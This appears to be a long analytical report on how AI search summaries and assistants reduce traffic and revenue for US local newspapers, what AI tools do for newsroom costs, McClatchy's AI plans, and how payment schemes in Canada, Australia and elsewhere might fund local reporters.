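The 50% fall in traffic that Medill reported in October 2026 appears to update an earlier figure. In 2025 Medill found that visits to the websites of the 100 largest US newspapers had fallen by more than 45% in four years. According to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025), the data came from Comscore, an audience measurement company, and only 11 of the papers had gained traffic. The 100 largest papers are mostly city dailies, so a rural weekly's experience may be quite different.

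AI could well leave less local reporting to draw on. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Over two years, visits from traditional search engines fell by 60% at websites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at medium-sized sites and by 22% at large ones. The small sites aren't all newspapers, but many small-town papers are probably about that size. Fran Wills, who runs a cooperative of local media companies, puts those companies' overall losses at 25% to 50%, according to AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*.

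The timing of these losses does not prove that AI caused them. A four-year fall measured in 2025 began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. Many people were still following the pandemic closely in 2021. Social media companies have also tried to keep users on their own sites, and newspapers have cut staff, which gives people fewer reasons to visit newspaper sites.

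The starting date can also exaggerate a fall. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that visits to the 50 biggest US news sites dropped by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026. But July 2024 was an extraordinary month for news, in which Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google's search traffic to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but was down only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, traffic rose by about 18% before it fell, and nearly half of the fall reversed that rise.

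Some recent losses look faster than the earlier trend. *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (Culpepper, 2026) reports that PennLive, the website of the Harrisburg *Patriot-News* in Pennsylvania, had about 12.5 million visits in August 2025 and 8.2 million in August 2026. Visits fell by about a third in one year, whereas a 45% fall spread evenly over four years would be about 14% a year.

A few papers gained readers for reasons that had little to do with AI. The *Bozeman Daily Chronicle* in Montana redesigned its website, and visits rose by 49% in a month. The *Cape Coral Breeze*, a Florida weekly, more than doubled its traffic during a contest for the best local businesses. The *Cornell Daily Sun*, a student newspaper, gained about 1 million visits in September when it broke news of a lawsuit. The *Sun*'s case suggests that a paper can still attract readers with an important story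 of its own, but most council meetings don't produce such a story.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from these other influences. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. If each search led to at most one click, those figures imply that about 47 in every 100 searches produced a click without the summaries and 29 with them. Users were no more satisfied with their searches when they had the summaries.

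Because the experiment was randomized, a busy news month or a newspaper's staff cuts can't explain the result. But the effect is too small to account for a 50% fall in traffic on its own. A newspaper that got every visit from search would lose 38% of its traffic, and one that got 40% of its visits from search would lose about 15%. Two weeks may be too short to capture the full effect, however, since habits can change slowly and some people may stop using search engines.

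Assistants link to their sources, but few people follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined a month of browsing by 900 US adults. When a results page had an AI Overview, they clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits. They also clicked on fewer links overall and were more likely to stop browsing than when there was no overview. This doesn't prove that the overviews changed their behaviour, because Google may show more of them for simple questions, after which people would have stopped browsing anyway.

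The *Impact of AI Search Summaries* study estimated how these summaries affect Wikipedia. They often cite Wikipedia, which might bring it readers, but they may also make a visit unnecessary. Earlier research had found that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, but the study did not find the same benefit for Wikipedia. Reddit may be different because people go there to talk to each other as well as to find facts.

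The Wikipedia data probably understate the effect of seeing a summary. Only some of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, the data combined Google with other search engines, and Google showed summaries for only some queries. If half of the searches in the data had AI summaries and those searches brought 20% fewer visits, visits overall would fall by only 10%.

A newspaper's site is like Wikipedia when someone wants a single fact, such as the result of a vote, and more like Reddit when readers come for an argument in the comments or a columnist they enjoy. None of these studies measures local newspapers separately, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain.

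### How much revenue goes with the visits

A newspaper that loses half its visits may lose much less than half its income. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, cites research by the consulting firm Mather showing that news publishers' traffic had fallen for 18 months in a row. Publishers were losing casual readers faster than regular ones, and regular readers were visiting about as often as before. Someone who arrives from a search, reads one article and leaves sees a few advertisements but seldom subscribes.

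Mike Reed, chief executive of USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), says the newspaper chain earns little from search visitors. PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* reports that he is considering blocking Google's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for its search engine, but would prefer a licensing deal.

A publisher that blocks AI companies' crawlers could lose more readers than it saves. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman used a difference-in-differences design and found that large publishers that blocked the crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors compared with publishers that did not. A local paper might fare differently, especially if no other outlet reports the same facts.

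Casual readers still matter because some of them later subscribe. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that the chain, which has 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, had 39% fewer unique visitors and 17% fewer paying digital subscribers than a year earlier. A chain that loses a sixth of its digital subscribers every year will soon have trouble paying reporters. McClatchy's own newsroom cuts may also have driven some subscribers away.

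AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the recent closures of small papers, many of which depend on print. Fischer (2026) reports in *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* that the ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than 10% of the past year's closures, while smaller independent owners accounted for roughly a third. Small publishers have also had to pay sharply higher prices for paper. The Local News Initiative reports that by April 2026 the United States had only one newsprint producer left. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, told the Initiative that a recession would soon cause an enormous number of newspapers to fail.

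### Which parts of reporting get cheaper

AI saves reporters the most time when the material already exists as text or sound. It can transcribe a recording, search a thousand pages of contracts, translate a finished story or shorten it for a newsletter. It helps much less with persuading a nervous clerk to talk or noticing who leaves a meeting with whom.

This invented example shows how many hours a reporter might spend on one council story in English and Spanish:

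| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Following the meeting | 3 | 1 |
| Searching records | 2 | 1 |
| Phoning officials and bidders | 3 | 3 |
| Meeting sources | 2 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 1 |
| Translating and checking the Spanish | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

AI cuts the total by 40%, from 15 hours to nine, so the same reporter could produce two thirds more stories. Even if the other four tasks took no time, phoning and meeting people would still take five hours, so the reporter could at most triple the number of stories. An AI agent might take over some of the routine calls and records requests, which would raise that limit. But the reporter saves two of the six hours by reading a transcript instead of attending the meeting, so councillors no longer see a reporter in the room.

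The most promising use of AI may be finding the few meetings that deserve a reporter's attention. Suppose 20 local councils and boards post recordings of a total of 40 meetings a month, and four contain an important story. A tool that catches 80% of those stories and wrongly flags 10% of the other meetings would give the reporter about seven meetings to look into. The reporter would find three of the stories and miss one. Without the tool, one person could not follow all 40 meetings, so some of those three stories might never come out. The tool would still miss anything officials avoided saying in public.

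Newsrooms have used software in this way for several years. Michigan Radio, a public broadcaster, built a tool called Minutes that transcribes recordings of city council meetings and alerts reporters to keywords. In 2023 the Associated Press announced a project to extend Minutes and provide tools for four other newsrooms. One of these, the Puerto Rican newspaper *El Vocero*, used AI to publish Spanish-language alerts based on data from the US National Weather Service. Minutes can lead a reporter to facts that few people know, while *El Vocero*'s alerts repeat information that the weather service has already published. The alerts are valuable before a hurricane, but they don't help the newsroom learn more about the government.

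Replacing a newsroom with AI is much riskier than giving reporters better tools. *A right wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* reports in its headline that all of them closed. AI clearly did not keep the papers open, but they may have been failing already, so the closures don't prove that AI caused them.

### When the savings outweigh the losses

A newsroom's incentive to report a story depends on the story's cost and the revenue it brings in. At $30 an hour, the story in the table costs $450 without AI and $270 with it. Suppose it brings in $500 from subscriptions and advertising. If assistants pass on the main facts and the newspaper loses 38% of that revenue, the remaining $310 still covers the $270 cost. If the newspaper loses half, $250 remains and the story loses money even with AI.

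A whole newspaper has less room for losses, because AI's savings on reporting apply to only part of its costs. Suppose a paper has $500,000 a year in revenue, and spends $200,000 on reporters and $300,000 on printing, delivery, rent and everything else. AI saves 40% of the reporters' time, the other costs stay the same, and the owner spends whatever is left on reporters:

| Revenue lost | Left for reporters | Reporting compared with before AI |
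|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 167% |
| 10% | $150,000 | 125% |
| 16% | $120,000 | 100% |
| 20% | $100,000 | 83% |
| 30% | $50,000 | 42% |

The paper can do more reporting than before only if it loses less than 16% of its revenue, even though AI saves 40% of its reporters' time. In general, the most revenue it can lose without reporting less is

share of reporting time saved × (spending on reporters ÷ total revenue)

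A newsroom with no printing press and little rent could withstand a much larger loss, since most of its money goes to reporters. AI might also lower the paper's other costs, and cutting those by 10% would raise the limit from 16% to 22%.

The example optimistically assumes that the owner spends all the savings on reporting. The owner could keep the money or use it to pay debts. Small newsrooms also have trouble cutting staff gradually, because a paper with one reporter can't easily reduce that position to 83% of its current hours.

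Joseph Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet built a more general model in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (2025). They assume that producers of true and false news both earn money from visits, and people differ in how well they can tell the two apart. AI makes information easier to process and pass on, but also takes visits away from producers and can make falsehoods cheaper to create. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that without adequate regulation, the amount of true information may fall and the share of false information may rise.

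The model explains how people could find existing facts more easily while producers uncover fewer new ones. It doesn't predict how large either effect will be in a particular town. It also gives less weight to motives other than money, which matter to a nonprofit newsroom or an owner who stays in business out of loyalty to the town.

### McClatchy's plan

McClatchy has embraced AI more openly than most newspaper companies, and it has been cutting reporters at the same time. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 journalists at the *Miami Herald*, the *Kansas City Star* and more than a dozen other outlets. Some papers lost as much as 30% of their staff, according to *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026), published on the day of the layoffs.

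McClatchy laid off ten of the *Idaho Statesman*'s 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving nine people, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In Washington state, the *News Tribune* in Tacoma lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools, and the *Tri-City Herald* lost its only Spanish-speaking reporter. Software can translate the *Herald*'s English stories, but someone still has to win the trust of Spanish-speaking residents who have information the paper lacks. Layoffs at the *Lexington Herald-Leader* in Kentucky included its city government reporter, a politics reporter and the politics editor, according to the public radio station WKYU (2026).

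On November 6, McClatchy's executives told the remaining staff that the company's traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business, according to Keierleber, who obtained a recording of the meeting. They presented a plan called Project Catalyst, under which AI agents would take over repetitive tasks throughout the company. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said the plan could "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

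McClatchy has also launched four websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. They cover true crime, life in the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport. Trend Hunter, which McClatchy bought in 2024, supports the sites and sells products such as a $249 light therapy cap for regrowing hair. Kristine Sherred, a *News Tribune* reporter who chairs the union for McClatchy's journalists in Washington state, said of the meeting, "Our takeaway was that it wasn't about news."

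The plan could still help local reporting if the new sites make money and McClatchy spends it on reporters. Newspapers have long used sport and classified advertising to help pay for council coverage. But McClatchy's debt payments already consume much of its profit. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* that Joe Settineri, McClatchy's chief financial officer, compared the debt to a home loan: "we have to pay it down or you lose the house". He also said the company must stabilise its existing business before the AI projects can succeed. Any savings are therefore unlikely to go to reporters first.

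It is unclear how much AI was to blame for the layoffs. Someone close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the cuts were due to "business performance in some areas" and not to AI. This may mean only that AI didn't take over the reporters' work. If AI summaries reduced McClatchy's traffic, they could still have led to the cuts by hurting its business.

### More articles, not necessarily more reporting

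McClatchy's content scaling agent, an AI tool, turns a reporter's story into versions of different lengths. McClatchy's guidance requires a person to review each version before publication, according to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*. McClatchy's papers differ in what they tell readers about the tool. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, for example, has credited the original reporters and said it used AI to help produce the new version. In May 2026, reporters at several McClatchy papers refused to let the company put their names on these versions.

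Such a tool can make a shrinking newsroom look busier. Suppose ten reporters write 40 stories a week. If the paper lays off four of them, the other six write 24. If AI then turns each story into three articles, the paper publishes 72 articles a week, 80% more than before, even though it does 40% less reporting. The extra versions may help readers in a hurry, but an assistant can already shorten the original for them.

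*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) analyzed 186,000 articles collected from the websites of about 1,500 US newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at smaller local outlets, in certain ownership groups, and on subjects such as weather and technology.

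This does not mean that AI did 9% of the reporting, because a reporter may have gathered the facts and used AI to write them up, or a program may have turned a weather forecast into an article without anyone reporting. Detectors also make mistakes. According to Abu-Fadel, Keierleber's article cites an estimate from another detection company, Originality.ai, that AI may have written as much as 20% of recent articles in McClatchy's papers. The two figures come from different detectors, newspapers and years, so they don't show that AI use has doubled.

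Russell and colleagues also checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Articles that Pangram flagged were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as articles it classified as human-written. AI may not be the only reason, since newsrooms that publish AI text may also have fewer editors to catch errors.

These mistakes can spread through AI assistants. If a local paper publishes an AI-written article with an invented quotation, an assistant may retrieve the article and present the quotation as something a local reporter heard. A resident who checked the link would find the quotation in the newspaper.

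### How to tell which force is winning

The number of reporters is the most basic measure of local reporting. The Local News Impact Consortium's *SCOPE IT* (2026), a guide to measuring employment in journalism, advises researchers to settle the purpose of the count, the definitions, the area and the period before they begin. These choices can change the count a great deal. A food writer, a freelancer who files twice a month and a reporter who covers four counties could each count as one journalist, or as much less than one if the question is who covers a particular town council.

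The evidence on jobs is mixed. McClatchy, USA Today Co. and Lee Enterprises all made severe cuts in late summer 2026, according to the Local News Initiative. But Zhao and Berman found no sign that AI was replacing editorial jobs, and editorial work made up a growing share of new job listings. A larger share of fewer listings can still mean fewer jobs, however, and their data predate the 2026 layoffs.

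If AI makes reporters more productive, a town could have fewer of them and still get more reporting, so researchers would need to measure what the reporters find out. They could sample stories and count those with at least one relevant fact that was not already public, such as the losing bidder's complaint in the earlier rubbish contract example. Two rewrites of a press release would count as zero, and three versions of one investigation would count as one.

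They could also calculate the share of council and school board meetings that reporters covered, counting meetings they attended separately from those they followed only by transcript. A newspaper that used to attend 12 meetings a month and now attends four but checks transcripts of 30 may discover more than before. However, officials might behave less carefully when no reporter is in the room.

A newspaper chain could test the tools properly by introducing them at some papers before others. Adams MultiMedia, which owns more than 150 newspapers, introduced its website redesign in a similar way, starting with the *Bozeman Daily Chronicle*. If the company gave a meeting-monitoring tool to 20 randomly chosen papers a year before the rest, and kept the number of reporters the same, researchers could compare how many original stories each group published.

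## Can payments from AI companies keep local newsrooms alive?

Payments from AI companies could help some local newsrooms survive, but small-town papers are unlikely to get much unless a law bases the payments on how many reporters they employ. Most voluntary deals have gone to large publishers and newsrooms in cities. Canada and Australia have passed laws to make technology companies pay for news, but neither law requires the companies behind stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT to pay.

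A weekly paper in a town of 4,000, where an editor and one reporter produce the news, can serve as an example for comparing the possible sources of money.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's best-known local partner is Axios, an American news company that publishes email newsletters about individual cities. *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes their three-year deal. OpenAI covers the start-up costs of 13 newsletters, including staff, and gives Axios free use of its business tools. In return, OpenAI may train its models on Axios's free articles. ChatGPT can also quote and summarise Axios stories, with links, as Axios reported when the deal began in January 2025.

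The two companies keep the price secret. In August 2026 Axios was advertising local jobs at $65,000 to $125,000, so one reporter for each of the 13 newsletters would cost roughly $1.2 million a year in salaries.

Axios chose Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, as the first four places. Huntsville has no daily newspaper, but researchers would not usually call the other three news deserts. The nine newsletters added in 2026 came with new reporting jobs in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio, according to Cohen. They bring the planned total for Axios Local to 43 communities, and OpenAI is paying for fewer than a third of them.

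Two of the new newsletters cover Arapahoe and Douglas counties, which are next to Denver and together have about a million residents. One journalist, Robert Sanchez, writes both. Other outlets already have several reporters in the area, so these counties are not short of news by rural standards. But the deal has produced some original reporting. For a story about how police use AI, Sanchez had ChatGPT draft a public records request and then compare the files he received with his request. Three were missing, and he got them by the end of the day.

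Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told CJR that serving places with no news coverage would be "the Holy Grail", but that Axios must first prove the business works in established markets. Axios Local is not yet profitable. He would consider it a great success if every city made a profit within five years, but OpenAI has agreed to pay for only three.

The town of 4,000 would get nothing from this deal, and Axios seems unlikely ever to make money there. Its local newsletters have more than 2 million subscribers, or about 50,000 per city. A newsletter in the town would have only 800, even if one in five residents subscribed.

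OpenAI also supports the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds nonprofit local newsrooms, so a commercial weekly would not qualify. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the charity $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits for its technology over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. A 2023 deal provided the same amount of cash and $5 million in credits, and 31 newsrooms received grants. If all the cash had gone to those newsrooms, they would have received about $160,000 each on average, but the deal also helped launch a studio that builds AI tools. Newsrooms used the support for work such as fundraising, translation and data analysis, which can free up a reporter's time but is not the same as hiring one.

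Large publishers have been paid much more. OpenAI's 2024 licence with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and many other papers, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year for one company, compared with $2.5 million a year in cash for the American Journalism Project's whole network of more than 50 newsrooms. Meta has AI licences with News Corp, Reuters, Fox News, Newsmax and *Le Monde*.

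Part of the reason is the cost of making a deal. If lawyers charge $20,000 to negotiate a licence, an AI company will pay that for a deal that covers dozens of newspapers, but not for one with a single weekly whose archive is worth $2,000 to it.

### Would AI companies gain by paying for reporters?

In *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem* (2025), Steven Waldman, president of the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, argues that AI companies should fund local news out of self-interest. He points out that developers can fix an assistant that names the wrong pope, but no software can supply local facts that nobody has reported. Without local papers, assistants have to rely more on press releases, social media and rumours. Better reporting, he argues, would make users more loyal and reduce what companies spend on filtering out bad information and defending lawsuits. Waldman thinks a few billion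 dollars a year would be enough.

The argument works better for cities than for small towns. In the earlier example, a reporter cost $2 a year per user in a city of 200,000 but $100 in a town of 4,000. OpenAI's revenue in August 2026, including what businesses pay, came to only about $33 a year per weekly user.

Even in the city, other companies could free ride. But only a company that pays gets legal permission to use the articles, and it also gets good publicity. VandeHei said of OpenAI, "They need some wins." When Waldman asked ChatGPT why AI companies should invest in local news, its reasons included winning favour with policymakers.

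The wish for a good reputation can still motivate an AI company to fund a newsroom despite free-riding, because a rival can copy the facts in a story but can't take credit for the funding. It is an unreliable source of money, though, because a few well-publicised projects may improve a company's image as much as a reporter in every news desert would. Tom Rubin, who oversees OpenAI's content deals, describes its local partnerships as part of the company's mission and not a commercial necessity, according to Axios. That makes spending on an unprofitable town easier to justify, but it also means that OpenAI could stop without hurting its business.

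Waldman's other proposal doesn't depend on profit. When he wrote, OpenAI's nonprofit parent was about to receive shares worth around $100 billion in the commercial company. Waldman suggests using $10 billion of that for an endowment, which would produce $450 million a year. That is enough for about 5,600 reporters at $80,000 each, or nearly two for every US county. Free-riding by rivals would not be a reason for the nonprofit to refuse, because its stated purpose is to benefit everyone, including people who use other companies' assistants.

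Such a large endowment would also mean that thousands of reporters owed their jobs to an organisation tied to a company they may need to investigate. Axios has published damaging stories about OpenAI, and its local reporters have covered disputes over data centres in cities where OpenAI funds its newsrooms. But Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its coverage of the company, and an employee told CJR that the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy. An independent board that had to pay every qualifying newsroom by a fixed formula would reduce the risk. Waldman prefers a subsidy for each local reporter a newsroom keeps or hires, which would be easy to turn into such a formula.

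### Charging for each use

Publishers can also charge an AI company each time its software opens one of their pages, which is known as payment per crawl. TollBit runs a marketplace where publishers and AI companies can arrange these payments. Microsoft has been considering deals that would pay publishers each time it uses their work.

Small papers would earn little from this, even though anyone can join and the price can be the same for everyone, because few people ask about any one small town. ChatGPT gets a million prompts a week about local news, or 52 million a year. If all of them came from the United States and were spread evenly over the population, a town of 4,000 would account for about 600 a year. At one cent each, the town's weekly paper would earn $6. To pay for its reporter, it would have to charge about $130 per question.

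Even if people asked assistants 50 times as many local questions as OpenAI counts, the newspaper would need about $2.60 per question. No company is likely to pay that much, since reading the web pages for an answer cost 2 cents in the earlier example.

A small paper can't easily demand a higher price, either. If it blocks an assistant because the company behind it refuses to pay, the assistant can answer from the council's website instead. Searchable's British test suggests that ChatGPT already does this for most local questions. The answers may get worse, but few users would notice and even fewer would cancel a subscription.

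Small papers could do better by selling a collective licence, in which many publishers negotiate together and divide the proceeds. A thousand weeklies would need only one contract, and losing access to all of them would matter more to an AI company than losing access to one. At present, though, publishers have reason to negotiate separately. Matt Pearce, of Rebuild Local News, told CJR that a newsroom often gains more from making its own deal with an AI company than from suing it, but the deal does nothing for anyone else.

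### Payment by click or by reporter

A group of publishers that wins a payment still has to decide how to divide it. In this invented example, three publishers share $1 million:

| Publisher | Reporters | Clicks a year | Payment by clicks | Payment by reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National paper | 80 | 18 million | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| City daily | 18 | 1.95 million | $97,500 | $180,000 |
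| Town weekly | 2 | 50,000 | $2,500 | $20,000 |

The weekly gets eight times as much when payment depends on the number of reporters as when it depends on clicks. Payment by click repeats the problem that made the weekly unprofitable, because a story about a small town attracts fewer readers than one about the president. The national paper gets most of the money either way, because it employs most of the reporters.

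The two methods also reward different behaviour. A publisher paid by clicks or crawls can earn more by using AI to turn one story into three. Payment for employing reporters gives publishers a reason to keep them, although the formula doesn't measure whether those reporters are finding out anything new.

### Canada's Online News Act

In June 2023, Canada passed the Online News Act, a bargaining code meant to make Google and Meta pay news publishers when their services linked to news. That summer, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so it had no links to pay for. Google negotiated and agreed to pay C$100 million (about US$72 million) a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for a five-year exemption from bargaining with individual publishers. Google Search is now the only service the Act regulates, according to the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator.

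The Canadian Journalism Collective, a nonprofit, distributes Google's money mainly according to the hours employees spend producing news. CTV News' *Google signs deal with organization to distribute $100M to Canadian news companies* reports that the public broadcaster can receive at most C$7 million and that other broadcasters also face a limit. The collective estimated that newspapers and online publishers would get C$13,798 for each full-time journalist, and broadcasters about half that, according to iNFOnews.ca. An industry group expected C$18,000 to C$20,000 once the collective had turned down ineligible applicants.

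By the collective's estimate, the weekly in our example would get about C$27,600 a year for its editor and reporter. That would be a real help, but it would not cover either salary. If the reporter left, the paper would probably get nothing, because an outlet needs at least two full-time employees to qualify.

Some early payments were much smaller. J-Source, a Canadian website about journalism, reports that the *Drumheller Mail*, in a small Alberta town, got about C$5,000, while the newspaper chain Postmedia initially got C$4.2 million. At the estimated rate of C$6.90 an hour, C$5,000 would pay for about 725 hours, or a little over a third of a full-time job. The payment may have been a first instalment, or the paper may have claimed only part of its staff's time.

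The rules also excluded some of the newsrooms that most needed help, including two described in the Reuters Institute's *How Google’s funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025). IndigiNews, which has three reporters covering Indigenous communities, missed out on an estimated C$55,000 because the money went to its former parent company. The *Rover*, in Montreal, did not qualify because it relied on freelancers and did not have two full-time employees. Its two owners put themselves on the payroll at minimum wage in the hope of qualifying next time.

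Meta's withdrawal shows the main weakness of a law that makes companies pay only if they carry news. Suppose news links earn a platform C$20 million a year and the law would cost it C$50 million. It can save C$30 million by removing the links. Publishers then get no payment and lose the readers who came through the platform. Google had more to lose, since people expect a search engine to find news.

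Alfred Hermida, a journalism scholar at the University of British Columbia, estimates that Canadian news organisations lost more than 85% of their engagement on Facebook. IndigiNews spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on Facebook advertisements so that people there can see its stories, which is about a third of the payment it missed. But Facebook's share of traffic to the *Tyee*, an online magazine in British Columbia, had already fallen from about 20% to almost nothing before the ban, so some of the loss would have happened anyway.

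Meta may soon bring news back. Its Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico in November 2026 that this would "very likely" happen through trade talks between Canada and the United States. Heer (2026) suspects in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* that the interview was meant to pressure the government. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) describes a deal that would exempt Meta without requiring it to pay for links. Meta would instead seek AI licences with Canadian publishers of its choice, probably large ones, judging by the licences it has signed elsewhere. MediaPolicy.ca relies on one anonymous source for this account, and the head of Canada's newspaper association doubts it.

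Canada's law is also tied to links, and Google is replacing many of them with AI answers. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Act to deal with AI. If nothing changes, Google will have a good argument for paying less when its agreement ends in 2029.

### Australia's new charge

Australia first tried a bargaining code in 2021. It led Google and Meta to make deals worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, as Fisher and Park (2026) report in *New laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*. But a platform could avoid the code by dropping news, as Meta did in Canada. The code's replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive, took effect on August 27, 2026. It applies to large search and social media companies even if they carry no news.

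KPMG's *Australia* (2026) describes a charge on large search and social media services. A company that earns more than A$250 million a year in Australian advertising revenue from these services must pay 2.75% of that revenue. It can reduce the charge by making deals with at least eight news companies. Each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized publisher takes A$2 off the charge, and each dollar it pays a larger one takes off A$1.50.

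A platform that earned A$1 billion from these advertisements would owe A$27.5 million, but could cancel the whole charge by paying small publishers A$13.75 million or large ones A$18.3 million. Paying small publishers is therefore cheaper, at least before legal costs. No publisher can account for more than a quarter of the offset, but Fisher and Park point out that a platform could give four companies 99% of the money and divide the last 1% among another four. The weekly in our example might share that 1% or get no deal at all.

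If the platforms pay the charge instead, the government passes the money on to news organisations. Ninety percent goes to registered publishers according to how many editorial workers they employ. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, explains that a worker at a small or regional outlet, or one serving a diverse community, counts as 1.2 workers. Editorial workers include people who discover, investigate or verify news, and their editors, but not presenters or opinion writers. This comes closer to paying for original reporting than a formula based on clicks would.

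The government expects the charge to raise A$350 million to A$400 million a year if platforms make no deals, according to ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news*. Suppose it raises A$375 million and the registered publishers employ the equivalent of 10,000 workers after weighting. The 10,000 is invented to give an idea of the scale. Each ordinary worker would bring in A$33,750 and each of the weekly's two workers A$40,500, so the paper would get A$81,000, enough to pay for one of them.

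A publisher must earn more than A$150,000 a year to register, and 35% of the roughly 200 members of Australia's association of local and independent publishers earn less. Those below the threshold can apply for grants from a separate pool, which gets 5% of the fund. Fisher and Park think this is not enough, but if the platforms paid in full, the pool would hold about A$19 million a year, which is a lot for outlets that small.

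If the platforms make enough deals, the fund will be empty. Small publishers would therefore do best if the platforms refused to bargain, even though the law is meant to encourage bargaining. The fund may be unusually large in its first year, because the charge applies retrospectively and some platforms had made few qualifying deals.

The law covers only some AI services. A search engine that uses a language model to summarise its results still has to pay, so Google can't avoid the charge by showing AI Overviews. But the law excludes services that mainly use language models, according to JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026). If people move from Google Search to ChatGPT, and advertisers follow them, the money for news will shrink. Removing the exclusion might not make OpenAI pay yet, because ChatGPT's Australian advertising revenue is probably still below the A$250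 million threshold.

The charge may also face pressure from abroad. Before it passed, Meta argued that it would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*).

### Competition authorities

Competition law gives governments another way to help publishers. South Africa's Competition Commission ended a two-year inquiry into media and digital platforms, including AI chatbots, in November 2025. Google agreed to provide R688 million (about $40 million) over five years, some of it for community outlets and those that publish in local languages. A negotiated package can reach small publishers that nobody would bargain with individually, but $8 million a year is little money for a country of more than 60 million people.

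European regulators have looked more closely at AI summaries. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work for AI answers on unfair terms. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search results.

A right to opt out gives a publisher bargaining power if losing its stories would hurt Google. A national newspaper might be able to demand payment. A small-town weekly that opted out would more likely keep some of its clicks but get no payment, and residents who rely on AI summaries would lose one of the few good sources about their town.

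### Have the payments saved any jobs?

It is too early to tell how Canada's payments have affected jobs. In a status report, the Government of Canada (2025) called a full analysis of the Act's impact premature. The *Logic*, a business news site with 26 staff, received C$170,000 and told the Reuters Institute that some of it would go towards hiring journalists. The *Tyee*, with about 25 staff, received C$128,000, mostly for rising costs. Money that covers rising costs may still prevent layoffs, but this effect can't be observed directly.

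Some publishers may be worse off even with the payments. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) cites an auditor's report in which some recipients said they had "made more money before the removal of news" from social media. The collective also paid out C$60 million before anyone had verified the claims, and has had to try to recover some of it. Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, has long criticised the Act, but the complaints he cites come from publishers who received its payments.

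An owner can also use the payments to replace money it would otherwise have spent on the newsroom. Australia tries to limit this by requiring publishers that take money from its fund to maintain their number of editorial workers for the following year. The rule doesn't require any new jobs, and a chain could meet it while moving a reporter from a small town to a city.

Researchers could use Canada's two-employee rule to measure the effect of payments. They could compare newsrooms that just qualified with similar ones that just missed out, and check which still had their reporters a few years later. They would have to leave out newsrooms that changed their staffing to qualify, as the *Rover* did.

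## What can public money and legal duties do?

Public money can pay for reporters in towns too small to support them, and several governments now subsidise newsroom jobs by formula. These subsidies reach small papers better than voluntary deals with AI companies do, but nobody has measured how many jobs they save. Legal duties could make assistants deliver existing information better, but they would not produce new reporting, such as coverage of council meetings. Most of these duties are still proposals.

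### What a subsidy has to achieve

A subsidy should pay for reporting that readers and advertisers won't fund, without letting officials choose who reports on them. Doing both is hard. An official who studied every newsroom might know where $50,000 would add a reporter, but could also use the money to reward friendly coverage. A fixed formula prevents that, but also pays papers for reporters they would have kept anyway.

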